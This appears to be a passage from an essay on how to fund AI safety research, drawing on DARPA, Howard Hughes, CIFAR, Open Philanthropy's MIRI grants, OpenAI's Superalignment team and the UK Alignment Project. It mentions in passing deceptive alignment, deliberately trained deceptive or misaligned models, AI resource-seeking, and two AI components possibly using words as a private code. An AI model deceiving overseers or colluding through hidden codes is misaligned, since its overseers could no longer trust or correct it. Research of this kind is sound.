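Kahn, Cooper and most of the other planners had left by the end of 1985. Ohlander had just drafted a scheme under which one contractor in each area of AI would combine the others' work into a complete system. Nobody formally adopted it, and Amarel, who disliked the idea, encouraged Carnegie Mellon to concentrate on its own vehicle. Roland and Shiman think the scheme never got a fair chance. It might have failed anyway, since Carnegie Mellon found that software from other laboratories was hard to fit into its system and often worked badly outside the laboratory.

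Funding for expert systems shows how hard it is to tell a correction from a mistake. Amarel raised it from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988. Schwartz, who had no stake in the earlier promises, planned to cut it to $3 million by 1990. He had good reason, because the general-purpose tools DARPA had paid for were not working. Boehm then arrived as a sceptic, changed his mind and restored the money Schwartz had taken from AI. One of his new applications used expert systems to plan military transport, and helped the US Army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Roland and Shiman report a claim that this application's value in the Gulf War repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI under Strategic Computing.

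If that claim is even roughly right, Schwartz was correct about the general-purpose tools but too pessimistic about narrower uses of the same technology. A single director with a ten-year term might have kept funding the tools or permanently cut funding for the whole field. Turnover among directors limited both errors, but researchers had to plan around funding priorities that changed every two years.

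Parallel computing escaped much of this disruption because Squires stayed for the whole decade. He knew its history and could wait for a second generation of machines. He also became so attached to speed that he neglected what the computers were for, and DARPA removed him in 1993 after complaints that the agency had favoured two suppliers. One of them, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy a year later.

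Before 1985, the computing office managed successions more carefully. It usually promoted someone from inside, often a deputy who had worked under the outgoing director. Amarel had about two months with Kahn, and Schwartz had no such apprenticeship. A safety funder could restore a longer overlap and ask the outgoing director to record why each agenda has support and what evidence would justify ending it. It could also let a new director choose all new grants immediately but require a six-month wait before ending old ones. Six more months of funding would cost little compared with rebuilding a research group, and the new director could still end an agenda that its founders were unwilling to give up.

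## Long commitments to people at Howard Hughes and CIFAR

Some funders, unlike DARPA in the 1980s, commit money to chosen people for years and accept that the early work may fail. Howard Hughes does this in biomedicine. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings researchers together in long-running programmes, supported neural network research this way when few others wanted to.

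### Why a contract for exploration forgives early failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) works out how an employer should pay people if it wants them to try new methods but can observe only whether they succeed or fail.

In each of the model's two periods, a worker can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method whose chance is unknown. The new method looks worse at first, but one success would make it look better than the conventional one. If exploring is worthwhile, the best plan is to try the new method in the first period, keep it if it succeeds, and switch to the conventional method if it fails.

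For example, suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time, while the new method has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working. A worker who uses only the conventional method can expect one success in two periods. A worker who tries the new method first, and returns to the conventional one if it fails, can expect 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

The employer therefore wants exploration, but has to infer from the results whether it took place:

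| Results in the two periods | Chance if the worker explores | Chance with the conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 40% | 25% |
| Success, then failure | 0% | 25% |
| Failure, then success | 30% | 25% |
| Failure, then failure | 30% | 25% |

A bonus for succeeding in the first period would discourage exploration, because conventional work succeeds then 50% of the time and exploration only 40%. A bonus for succeeding twice favours exploration. A worker who fails and then succeeds should also earn more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the conventional method hardly ever fails, an early failure can be the best evidence that the worker tried something new, and the cheapest contract may then reward it.

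The employer has to promise all this in advance. Manso found that a series of short contracts makes exploration more expensive to encourage, and sometimes impossible. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also makes the conventional method more attractive. The worker still needs prompt feedback to know when to give up on the new method, so a funder could keep its regular reviews but stop using them to decide who gets paid.

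Exploration is also worth more to someone who has longer to use a discovery. In the example, let *p* be the chance that the new method is the kind that always works, and *n* the number of periods. Trying it first gives *pn* + (1 − *p*)(*n* − 1)/2 successes on average, compared with *n*/2 for conventional work. Exploring is better if

*p* > 1/(*n* + 1)

With two periods, *p* has to exceed a third. With seven, an eighth is enough.

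### A test with lemonade stands

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these predictions on 379 people at a Harvard laboratory. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district. The school was a better location, but only for participants who also changed several other choices, so those who moved there usually lost money at first.

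The groups differed only in how the experimenters paid them.

| Pay | Early choices away from the business district | Players who ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods | 82% | 80% |
| The same, with dismissal after ten periods if profits were low | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with dismissal and a severance payment | 59% | 65% |

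Tolerating failure was not enough. Players on a fixed wage lost nothing by experimenting, but only 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those who would share the later profits. A charity that gives researchers a comfortable income and never asks about the results offers something closer to the fixed wage than to the contract in the third row.

The threat of dismissal eliminated the benefit of the delayed reward. Players could avoid dismissal by staying in the business district, and Ederer and Manso note that their result depends on this. The severance payment seems to have helped, though less certainly than the table suggests, because the last two rows leave out the players who were dismissed. When the researchers included everyone's choices up to the tenth period, the threat of dismissal still clearly did harm, but the benefit of severance was within the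 margin of error.

The experiment took about an hour, and players saw their profits after every period. Researchers in Shanghai and Singapore have registered a replication of the three main comparisons. The AEA RCT Registry entry, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, lists it as ongoing, with an end date of April 2026.

### Howard Hughes investigators and their peers

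Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for the same effect in real scientific careers by comparing Howard Hughes investigators with similar scientists who depended on NIH grants. Howard Hughes appointed people for five years at a time, was lenient at their first review, and withdrew funding gradually if it did not renew them. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specified project, and a scientist whose project failed could not count on a second chance.

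About 70 of the scientists had joined Howard Hughes in the mid-1990s. The comparison group was nearly 400 winners of prestigious prizes for young researchers, such as Pew and Searle scholarships. The economists gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records most resembled the investigators', then measured how each group's work changed after the appointment date.

The investigators published about 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also changed topics more, judging by the subject keywords attached to their papers. They had more failures too, with about 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before.

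Selection remains a worry because Howard Hughes tries to find people who are about to do important work, and its reviewers may have heard about discoveries that were not yet in print. Matching on past publications can't correct for that. Azoulay and colleagues answer that if the committee had merely spotted rising stars, those scientists would not have had more failures. This is a fair point, but in their figures, failures rose about as much as total output, so the share of weak papers hardly changed. The change of topics is better evidence that the appointment affected what people worked on.

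Howard Hughes also gave its investigators more money, prestige and freedom than an NIH grant did. The study measured the combined effect, so we can't tell how much of it came from patience. All the scientists also had excellent records, so the study did not test the judgement a safety funder makes when it commits to a promising 25-year-old for five years.

### How neural networks lost their American funders

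Most biologists would have agreed that the Howard Hughes investigators were good. But patient funding is harder to defend when most experts think a whole approach is mistaken, as they came to think of neural networks.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt began building the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes the Navy's 1958 announcement, after which the *New York Times* reported that the machine would one day walk, talk and be conscious. In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron correctly reported whether a square was on the left or right in 97 of 100 trials. It could not have told a square from a triangle of similar size if both had appeared in random positions.

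Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers give a computer explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Minsky told Olazaran that by about 1965 the perceptron groups wanted money for bigger machines but "didn't seem to be going anywhere". Papert later admitted that part of the motive for their 1969 book, *Perceptrons*, was to stop neural networks from using up funding. Papert's essay *One AI or Many?*, on The Daily Papert, retells the story as a fairy tale in which a jealous sister wants "Lord DARPA" to herself and sends Minsky and Papert to kill her rival.

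Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* proved limits on perceptrons with one layer of adjustable connections. Minsky and Papert also doubted that more layers would help, but this was only a judgement, and Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that the possibilities were mostly unexplored. Many readers still took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless.

Rosenblatt's funding was already in trouble. DARPA had chosen symbolic AI, and Technology's Stories, an online history magazine, calls DARPA the primary funder of AI's first two booms. The Navy still paid for small projects but not for the large perceptrons Rosenblatt wanted to build. Congress then made things worse by demanding direct military uses. A colleague recalled that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which "melted like summer snow" within a few years. Rosenblatt died in a boating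 accident in 1971.

Accounts differ on how much funders were to blame. Olazaran attributes the verdict against neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI, including its control over resources. But his sociological method treats technical superiority as a product of controversy, so it could hardly have led him to conclude that neural networks lost because they didn't work. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* blames several factors, including government cuts. A commenter on *the perceptron controversy*, a LessWrong post, argues that networks large enough to be useful would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon.

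The field faced real technical obstacles, as nobody knew a good way to train networks with several layers. Two other leading groups, at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute, had given up before the book appeared. Funders had supported the field early on, and Minsky and Papert thought there had been as many as a hundred perceptron groups. According to Communications of the ACM, the Navy helped to pay for both Minsky's early work and Rosenblatt's, so at least one funder had backed both sides.

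More money in 1970 would therefore probably not have produced today's AI by 1980. But a few small grants might have led sooner to the training methods that revived the field in the 1980s. Minsky himself said ten years passed without another significant paper on the subject. Hardly anyone could make those grants because the dominant funder was committed to the rival approach.

### What CIFAR paid for

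Neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s, when other methods of machine learning worked better on the small datasets of the time. In 2004 CIFAR started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. CIFAR knew him well, having helped bring him to Canada in 1987. Published figures for the programme's cost vary, but most are around half a million Canadian dollars a year, or perhaps $5 million over the first decade.

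CIFAR's funding for the programme was far too small to run several laboratories. Universities paid the members' salaries, and Canada's science council supported much of their research with grants that usually lasted five years and did not tie them to one narrow project. CIFAR paid mainly for regular meetings, summer schools and some research time. The programme linked Hinton with Yann LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, and neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists. When the field's main conference turned down a workshop on deep learning in 2007, the group held its own nearby with CIFAR's help.

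In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, which persuaded more researchers to try them. Hinton's students then improved speech recognition. In 2012 a network he developed with two of them, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

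CIFAR's contribution to the success of deep learning is hard to separate from other causes. The winning network of 2012 needed more than a million labelled images and graphics processors designed for video games, and CIFAR paid for neither. The network also did not use the layer-by-layer method of 2006, which soon became unnecessary for most purposes. A Swiss group outside the programme had won several image-recognition contests with neural networks in 2011. So deep learning would probably have succeeded without CIFAR, though perhaps some years later and with fewer trained people ready to use it.

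A stage-gate review in 2008 could have either continued or ended the funding. The group had a new training method and growing interest from students, but no result that would have convinced a sceptic that neural networks would overtake their rivals. Its most impressive early result also turned out not to be the important one. CIFAR did better by backing people who could drop the training method when faster processors and more data made it unnecessary.

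### Patient bets that led nowhere

People tell the story of Hinton's programme because it succeeded. To know whether patient funding works, a funder would need a list of all the unpopular approaches that someone supported for years, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

A few long commitments are well-known failures. Japan supported logic programming for a decade in the Fifth Generation project. Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense as a vast set of rules, in 1984 and worked on it until his death in 2023, without a breakthrough comparable to deep learning. The Navy's small grants to Rosenblatt are an even closer comparison, because they funded his research on memory as well as on perceptrons. He spent part of the 1960s testing whether brain extracts from trained rats could transfer their learning to other rats, an idea most scientists later abandoned. His judgement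 about neural networks looks prescient now, but a funder who trusted it in 1966 would also have funded the rat experiments.

The one success among these four cases is not a reliable guide to the success rate, because obscure failures leave few records. Funders can instead ask how low the rate could be before patience stopped being worthwhile. If each programme costs $5 million and one in twenty succeeds, each success costs $100 million. That would be cheap for something as important as deep learning, even if the funding only made it arrive a few years sooner, but expensive for a modest advance. At $50 million per programme, each success would cost $1 billion, so the argument from CIFAR applies best to small groups that need little money.

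CIFAR's other programmes could help to fill this gap. It was also supporting work in subjects such as cosmology and quantum materials at the time, and an evaluator could check what each programme running in 2004 had achieved by 2024. That would still leave out the groups CIFAR turned down, but it would cover all the long bets one funder was backing at the time, rather than one famous case.

### When patience suits a safety agenda

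Long commitments make most sense for safety research where a funder would learn little from a stage gate. A mathematical theory of how networks learn is a good candidate, especially since it needs only a few able people. Expensive engineering projects are worse candidates, especially if general progress in AI may soon make them unnecessary. ARIA's director expected this to happen to the work funded by the agency's £18 million award.

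Funders should commit to the researcher rather than the agenda. In Manso's model, much of the value of exploring comes from the worker's freedom to return to the conventional method after a failure. A five-year grant that requires work on debate throughout gives the researcher a reason to keep defending debate after losing faith in it. Long-term donors to an organisation such as MIRI face a similar difficulty if its staff and reputation depend on one way of thinking.

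Rewarding late success is harder, because safety research has no measure comparable to the citations Howard Hughes could count or the contest CIFAR's researchers could win. The funder can still reward results that other people can check, such as a proof, a correct prediction about how a network will behave, or a convincing demonstration that the researcher's own approach fails. A funder that cannot name any result it would reward is close to offering the fixed wage from the lemonade experiment.

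A short deadline removes much of the benefit. In the earlier example, where conventional work is assumed to succeed half the time, a new approach needs better than a 50% chance of working to be worth trying if there is time for only one three-year attempt before 2030. If there is time for seven attempts before 2050, the threshold falls to 12.5%. A funder who thinks current methods have almost no chance with superhuman systems should explore even if there is time for only one attempt, but should then choose the approach most likely to be ready in time, not the one it would learn the most from.

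CIFAR waited eight years for the result that convinced most of the field. A programme that started now and took as long would succeed at the end of 2034. That would be useful if the later forecasts are right, but probably too late if superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027. A funder unsure of the date could put a limited share of its budget into such programmes and accept that the money will be wasted if the results come too late.

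A funder can also shorten the promise without reviving the threat of a sudden cut, which may keep good applicants away. Suppose a researcher costs £250,000 a year. A five-year commitment ties up £1.25 million. A two-year commitment, followed by either a renewal or one final year of funding, ties up £750,000 and leaves £500,000 that the funder can move if forecasts change. Like the severance payment in the experiment and the gradual reduction at Howard Hughes, the final year gives a researcher whose idea fails time to publish what went wrong and find other work. But two years is shorter than CIFAR or Howard Hughes allowed, and a researcher who expects the decision to depend on early results will still be tempted to choose something safe. So the funder would have to renew by default, and stop only if the deadline has moved or the researcher has stopped doing serious work.

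## MIRI and OpenAI's Superalignment team

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for several years at a time and let it choose its own research, much as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does with biologists. MIRI gave up its main line of research in 2020 because its leaders had lost hope in it. In 2023 OpenAI made a similar long-term commitment to its in-house Superalignment team, promising computing power for a four-year programme. It dissolved the team after ten months, before anyone could tell whether the research would work.

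### Agent foundations

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) argues that an AI system with almost any goal would do better with more resources, including those people are using. MIRI's agenda began from this worry, and its researchers wanted a mathematical account of how a system should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it doesn't help a program that must guess a distant digit of π before calculating it. A program deciding whether to install a new version of itself might look for a proof that the new version is safe. But Gödel showed that a powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program has no simple way to trust proofs from a successor that uses the same logic. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) calls the aim of this work "deconfusion", which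 means replacing muddled concepts with precise ones so that later developers can see the problem clearly. MIRI did not expect the answers to amount to a design for safe AI.

### The 2016 reviews

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research unusually hard to judge, so in 2016 it examined five recent results in detail. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part, and one programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The foundation concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential compared with other safety research. The output looked like one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. The advisers agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

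One paper did better. It presented software for the kind of self-checking logic that a self-updating program might need. Its outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes this reviewer's judgement that the work belonged in the "high-risk-high-reward quadrant" and a suggestion that MIRI next try the method on a real program. The foundation's advisers doubted that the problem would matter because they expected future AI to rely mainly on learned rules of thumb rather than proofs.

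In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He instead traced the disagreement to how hard alignment would be without a principled understanding of how a system reasons, and to whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Reviewers could not settle either question by reading individual papers.

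MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If so, good and bad agendas would fail such a review about equally often, and under the earlier formula the review would be worthless as a stage gate. But a weak applicant could make the same prediction. The choice of advisers also casts doubt on the review, because all four worked on or favoured machine learning, which MIRI considered too opaque to make safe. Paul Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work.

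The foundation gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It thought its own assessment might be wrong and that few other funders would support such unusual work. MIRI had also drawn people into the field and had often been useful in unpredictable ways. The foundation planned a deeper reassessment after two years and said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support without a stronger case for the research.

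### Why the grants grew

The next grant came after one year and was more than seven times as large.

| Date | Amount | Period | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff judgement after the technical reviews |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Staff judgement after one very positive new review |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |
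| April 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |

The 2019 amount includes money that Open Philanthropy added that November. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records another $150,000 in June 2018 to help programmers move into safety research. These five grants total about $14.8 million. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $15.9 million, but its totals can include matching funds.

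Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* explains the first increase. An outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety had praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical claims. The foundation had also made more safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. One of its programme officers had estimated a chance of about 10% that a mature version of the agenda would help significantly.

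ARPA-E's directors often fund a proposal that has one strong champion, and this approach suits a high-variance bet. But a funder that keeps asking reviewers will eventually find a champion for almost anything. Suppose each reviewer has a 5% chance of being impressed by a worthless agenda. With thirteen independent reviewers, the chance that at least one is impressed is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. The new reviewer's enthusiasm is stronger evidence than this calculation suggests, because of the reviewer's standing and because logical induction was among MIRI's best results. A funder can still protect itself by deciding beforehand how many reviewers to ask and how much weight to give a single enthusiast.

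The 2020 grant is harder to explain, because Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as it had before. A committee of staff and trusted outsiders set the amount. Each member divided a fixed budget among several organisations, and the foundation averaged their allocations. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* says the foundation tried this because it lacked the understanding to provide enough oversight, given how much of these organisations' funding it supplied. It also warns that other donors sometimes overestimated the depth of the foundation's investigations. A donor who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy had done so therefore added money but no independent judgement.

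In 2017 the foundation aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) notes that the foundation usually preferred not to give more, partly to protect the independence of the organisations it supported. By 2020 its share was about 60%, according to MIRI (2020).

### What a stage gate could have seen

By then much of the money went to different research from the work reviewed in 2016. In 2017 MIRI had started building software to test its ideas and was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains neural networks. It also continued its agent foundations work. MIRI said it would not publish the technical details any time soon because it had decided to keep most new research private by default. In 2018 it wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

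In December 2020, eight months after the foundation announced its largest grant, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Progress had been too slow for the time he thought remained before advanced AI. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the work, and the leaders began looking for a new plan. The agent foundations researchers kept publishing, so the announcement did not show whether the agenda that the foundation had reviewed four years earlier had failed.

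A gate could have caught one warning, MIRI's statement in December 2019 that it was making steady progress but was disappointed with its concrete results. MIRI had also written in 2018 that it had ideas about which short-term achievements would indicate progress. The foundation could have asked MIRI to list these achievements in confidence before the 2020 grant, and paid two or three people to review the unpublished work a year later. At least one of these reviewers should have shared MIRI's doubts about neural networks, to avoid repeating the 2016 argument.

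A weaker gate would have tested something outsiders could easily see. It could have used the trial on a real program that the reviewer suggested, and by September 2016 MIRI's collaborator was already finding the follow-up work slow. But Soares had said that MIRI did not intend to build practical AI out of such logic, so missing that target would have shown that the software was hard to build and little about whether the underlying ideas would help with alignment.

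If the foundation had split the 2020 grant into two annual payments, it could have reconsidered about $3.9 million in 2021. It should have withheld that money if it was backing the 2017 research, but if it was backing the people, their willingness to abandon a failed project was a reason to continue. Unrestricted money probably also made it easier for MIRI to admit that the project had failed, since MIRI did not have to keep defending it to receive the second year's payment.

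### What the money produced instead

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and explaining its pessimism. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, announced that policy and communication would probably now take priority over research. He wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public had responded to its warnings better than it expected. One colleague dissented in the same announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that technical evidence would persuade regulators and AI companies.

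Several useful results came from outside MIRI's main research effort. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, was the lead author of a 2019 paper that coined the term "deceptive alignment", and he later studied models deliberately trained to deceive at Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris left MIRI and went on to run Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. Bourgon says MIRI also helped set up a shared workspace for Redwood and other safety groups. MIRI thought its most interesting public work of 2020 was two new mathematical frameworks, one for describing agents and one for reasoning when none of an agent's hypotheses is true.

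*MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reports that a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, became a bestseller in 2025. Open Philanthropy could not have planned for the book in 2016, but it had expected MIRI to be useful in unpredictable ways. That vague expectation has proved more accurate than any specific hope for the research. It has a serious weakness as an argument for a grant, because any group of able people will produce something unexpected if funded for long enough. Nobody knows what the same $15 million would have produced elsewhere.

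### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use huge amounts of computing power to run it at scale. To trust this researcher, the team would need AI systems that helped people check other AI systems, and ways to search a model's behaviour and internal workings for problems. It also planned to train misaligned models deliberately to test whether its methods could detect them.

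In December the team published a study of whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. The study introduced performance gap recovered, the score Anthropic later used to test automated researchers. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the best method brought GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's performance. Results were much weaker on the data used to train ChatGPT to give preferred answers. The same month, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, offered outside researchers $10 million, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million and fellowships for graduate students.

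The team's main resource was to be 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had "secured to date". OpenAI did not specify the period, so this could mean very different amounts of computing power. The table assumes that OpenAI's computing capacity doubles every year.

| Meaning of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all capacity, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
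| A fifth of the 2023 machines, for four years | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| A fifth of one year's use of the 2023 machines, spread over four years | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The words "to date" rule out the first reading, although casual readers could easily have assumed it. The plan needed the most computing power at the end, to run automated researchers, but on either of the other readings the team's share would have been smallest then.

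Sutskever joined the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023. Altman returned within days and Sutskever lost his board seat, so the team had probably lost much of its protection well before it closed. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that week, moving its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* then reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and that the team's total never came close to 20%. According to the same report, nobody had told the team clearly how to calculate the 20%.

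### Where the people and ideas went

Leike joined Anthropic the same month, still working on scalable oversight, learning from weak supervisors, and automating alignment research. The nine copies of Claude that Anthropic later used to research weak supervision were an early version of the automated researcher he had proposed at OpenAI. Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. Some work continued at OpenAI, which in July published a method for training a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. Academics who had won the outside grants could also continue their work, because OpenAI could no longer reassign their money.

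The agenda therefore continued after the Superalignment team closed. The team's deadline would have been July 2027, and nobody has yet shown that automated researchers can align a system much more capable than people. But other funders should not count the closure as evidence against the research, just as they should not count ARIA's cancelled contest. MIRI's 2020 statement deserves more weight because it came from people who knew the work well and had good reason to want it to succeed. Even so, Soares could not tell whether another team might have done better, so the statement is stronger evidence against that project than against its whole paradigm.

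### What would have changed the outcome

Stronger written terms would have helped the Superalignment team more than they would have helped MIRI. OpenAI could have promised a fixed number of processor-hours each quarter, named the person who could withdraw them, and published how many the team used. The shortfall in computing power would have been visible within months, while Sutskever and Leike still had some bargaining power. Employees would still have struggled to enforce the promise against their own company. An outside funder has more leverage if it makes its payments conditional on the team receiving the computing power.

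In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, partly in return for another kind of leverage, a seat on the board. Its representative left the board in 2021, two years before the promise. A board seat gives a funder little protection if it ends before the risky period begins.

Independent funding could have kept the team together after a break with OpenAI, but money alone would not have replaced access to GPT-4's weights, which the team needed for its main experiment. A funder of work inside a company can ask for such access to continue for a fixed period after any reorganisation, and for the right to publish the results. It should also account for the risk that the company drops its commitment. If a company has an 80% chance each year of keeping its commitment, it has a 41% chance of keeping it for four years. That would reduce a four-year project's chance of success from 10% to 4%,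 unless someone else could take the project over.

MIRI needed its other donors when it changed direction. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dustin Moskovitz, who had paid for much of Open Philanthropy's earlier support through Good Ventures, which he co-founded, then gave $10 million. MIRI now focuses mainly on warning the public, so his gift does not mean that he thinks its earlier research succeeded.

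### How the funders explain it

Altman restated OpenAI's promise in August 2024, writing that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This version is no longer limited to 2023's computing resources, but it covers safety efforts of any kind, which can include stopping a chatbot from giving offensive answers. OpenAI could therefore keep the promise without devoting any computing resources to superintelligence safety.

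Open Philanthropy ended its committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two specialist teams. Its critics still disagree about what had guided its grants. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argues that the foundation expected advanced AI to be about 30 years away and put the chance of ruin below 10%, and that these beliefs determined who got money. A researcher who had worked at a centre the foundation funded replied that it held roughly these beliefs around 2020, but that they made little difference to technical grants because staff wanted to prepare for advanced AI arriving sooner anyway. He recalled a staff member refusing to tell him the foundation's views so that grantees wouldn't adapt their own to match.

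The 2016 reviews complicate Yudkowsky's complaint because the advisers thought agent foundations was least likely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. A foundation that shared his sense of urgency would therefore have had less reason to fund MIRI's mathematics and more reason to fund the public warnings that MIRI turned to in 2023. By then MIRI had decided that research like its own would probably come too late.

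## The Alignment Project's 60 grants

One decision can end a large commitment to a single team, as happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has instead made 60 grants of between £50,000 and £1 million through its Alignment Project, so most of the portfolio would survive if any one team failed or lost faith in its agenda.

The institute launched the project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, ARIA, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

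OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the new money. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company says it wanted to support "uncorrelated" work that would matter even if today's dominant methods stop working. It had no say in the selection, and its money funded more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted. At the average grant size, the £12 million that arrived after the launch would cover about 27 of the 60 projects.

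### Choosing 60 projects from 800 applications

UK AISI wanted to attract researchers who had never worked on AI safety, so it published its research agenda as separate lists of questions for each discipline. An economist or a cryptographer could go straight to their own. The fields included complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are for any computer), learning theory, game theory and cognitive science. UK AISI says it deliberately chose areas that the safety community underrates, which is close to what Krakovna recommended. Applicants could also propose other work, provided it would help to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions or to design systems that don't attempt them.

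The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In the first stage, applicants wrote at most 1,200 words on the problem, the planned results and the budget, much less than ARIA's 50-page application. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: the work had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and the team had to look able to deliver it.

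The institute's own experts, called research sponsors, reviewed these short proposals and selected 101. Each shortlisted team then had a few weeks to improve its plan with a sponsor's help. The sponsors had no control over the next stage, in which expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals and chose 60. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could not join the final panel because they might favour the teams they had helped.

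The sponsors did most of the selecting, although the process looks like selection by panel. They rejected about 87% of applications, and later reviewers rejected 41% of the rest. Under the published timetable, the sponsors had only about a week to read the applications, which would total almost a million words if every applicant used the full limit. A proposal based on an unfamiliar paradigm is easy to misjudge at that speed.

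A proposal also had to pass all five criteria, which is harder on unusual ideas than an average score would be. Suppose a conventional proposal has a 95% chance of passing each criterion and an unusual one has an 80% chance. If the judgements are independent, the conventional proposal has a 77% chance of passing all five and the unusual one has a 33% chance. ARPA-E's directors could rescue a proposal that one reviewer loved and another disliked. The Alignment Project's closest equivalent is the sponsor, who has no vote at the end.

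### Three projects and what their success would show

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is betting that an AI system can be useful without pursuing goals of its own. One part of its planned "Scientist AI" proposes hypotheses, and another part, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Another component tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it, which should help the system separate facts from opinions.

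If the project succeeds, it will show that an AI can judge claims reliably without acquiring hidden aims. The researchers will have to check that the two parts don't use ordinary words as a private code, a problem that ARC's judges considered in the ELK contest. Developers might also ignore a safe AI that only gives advice if their customers want agents that act.

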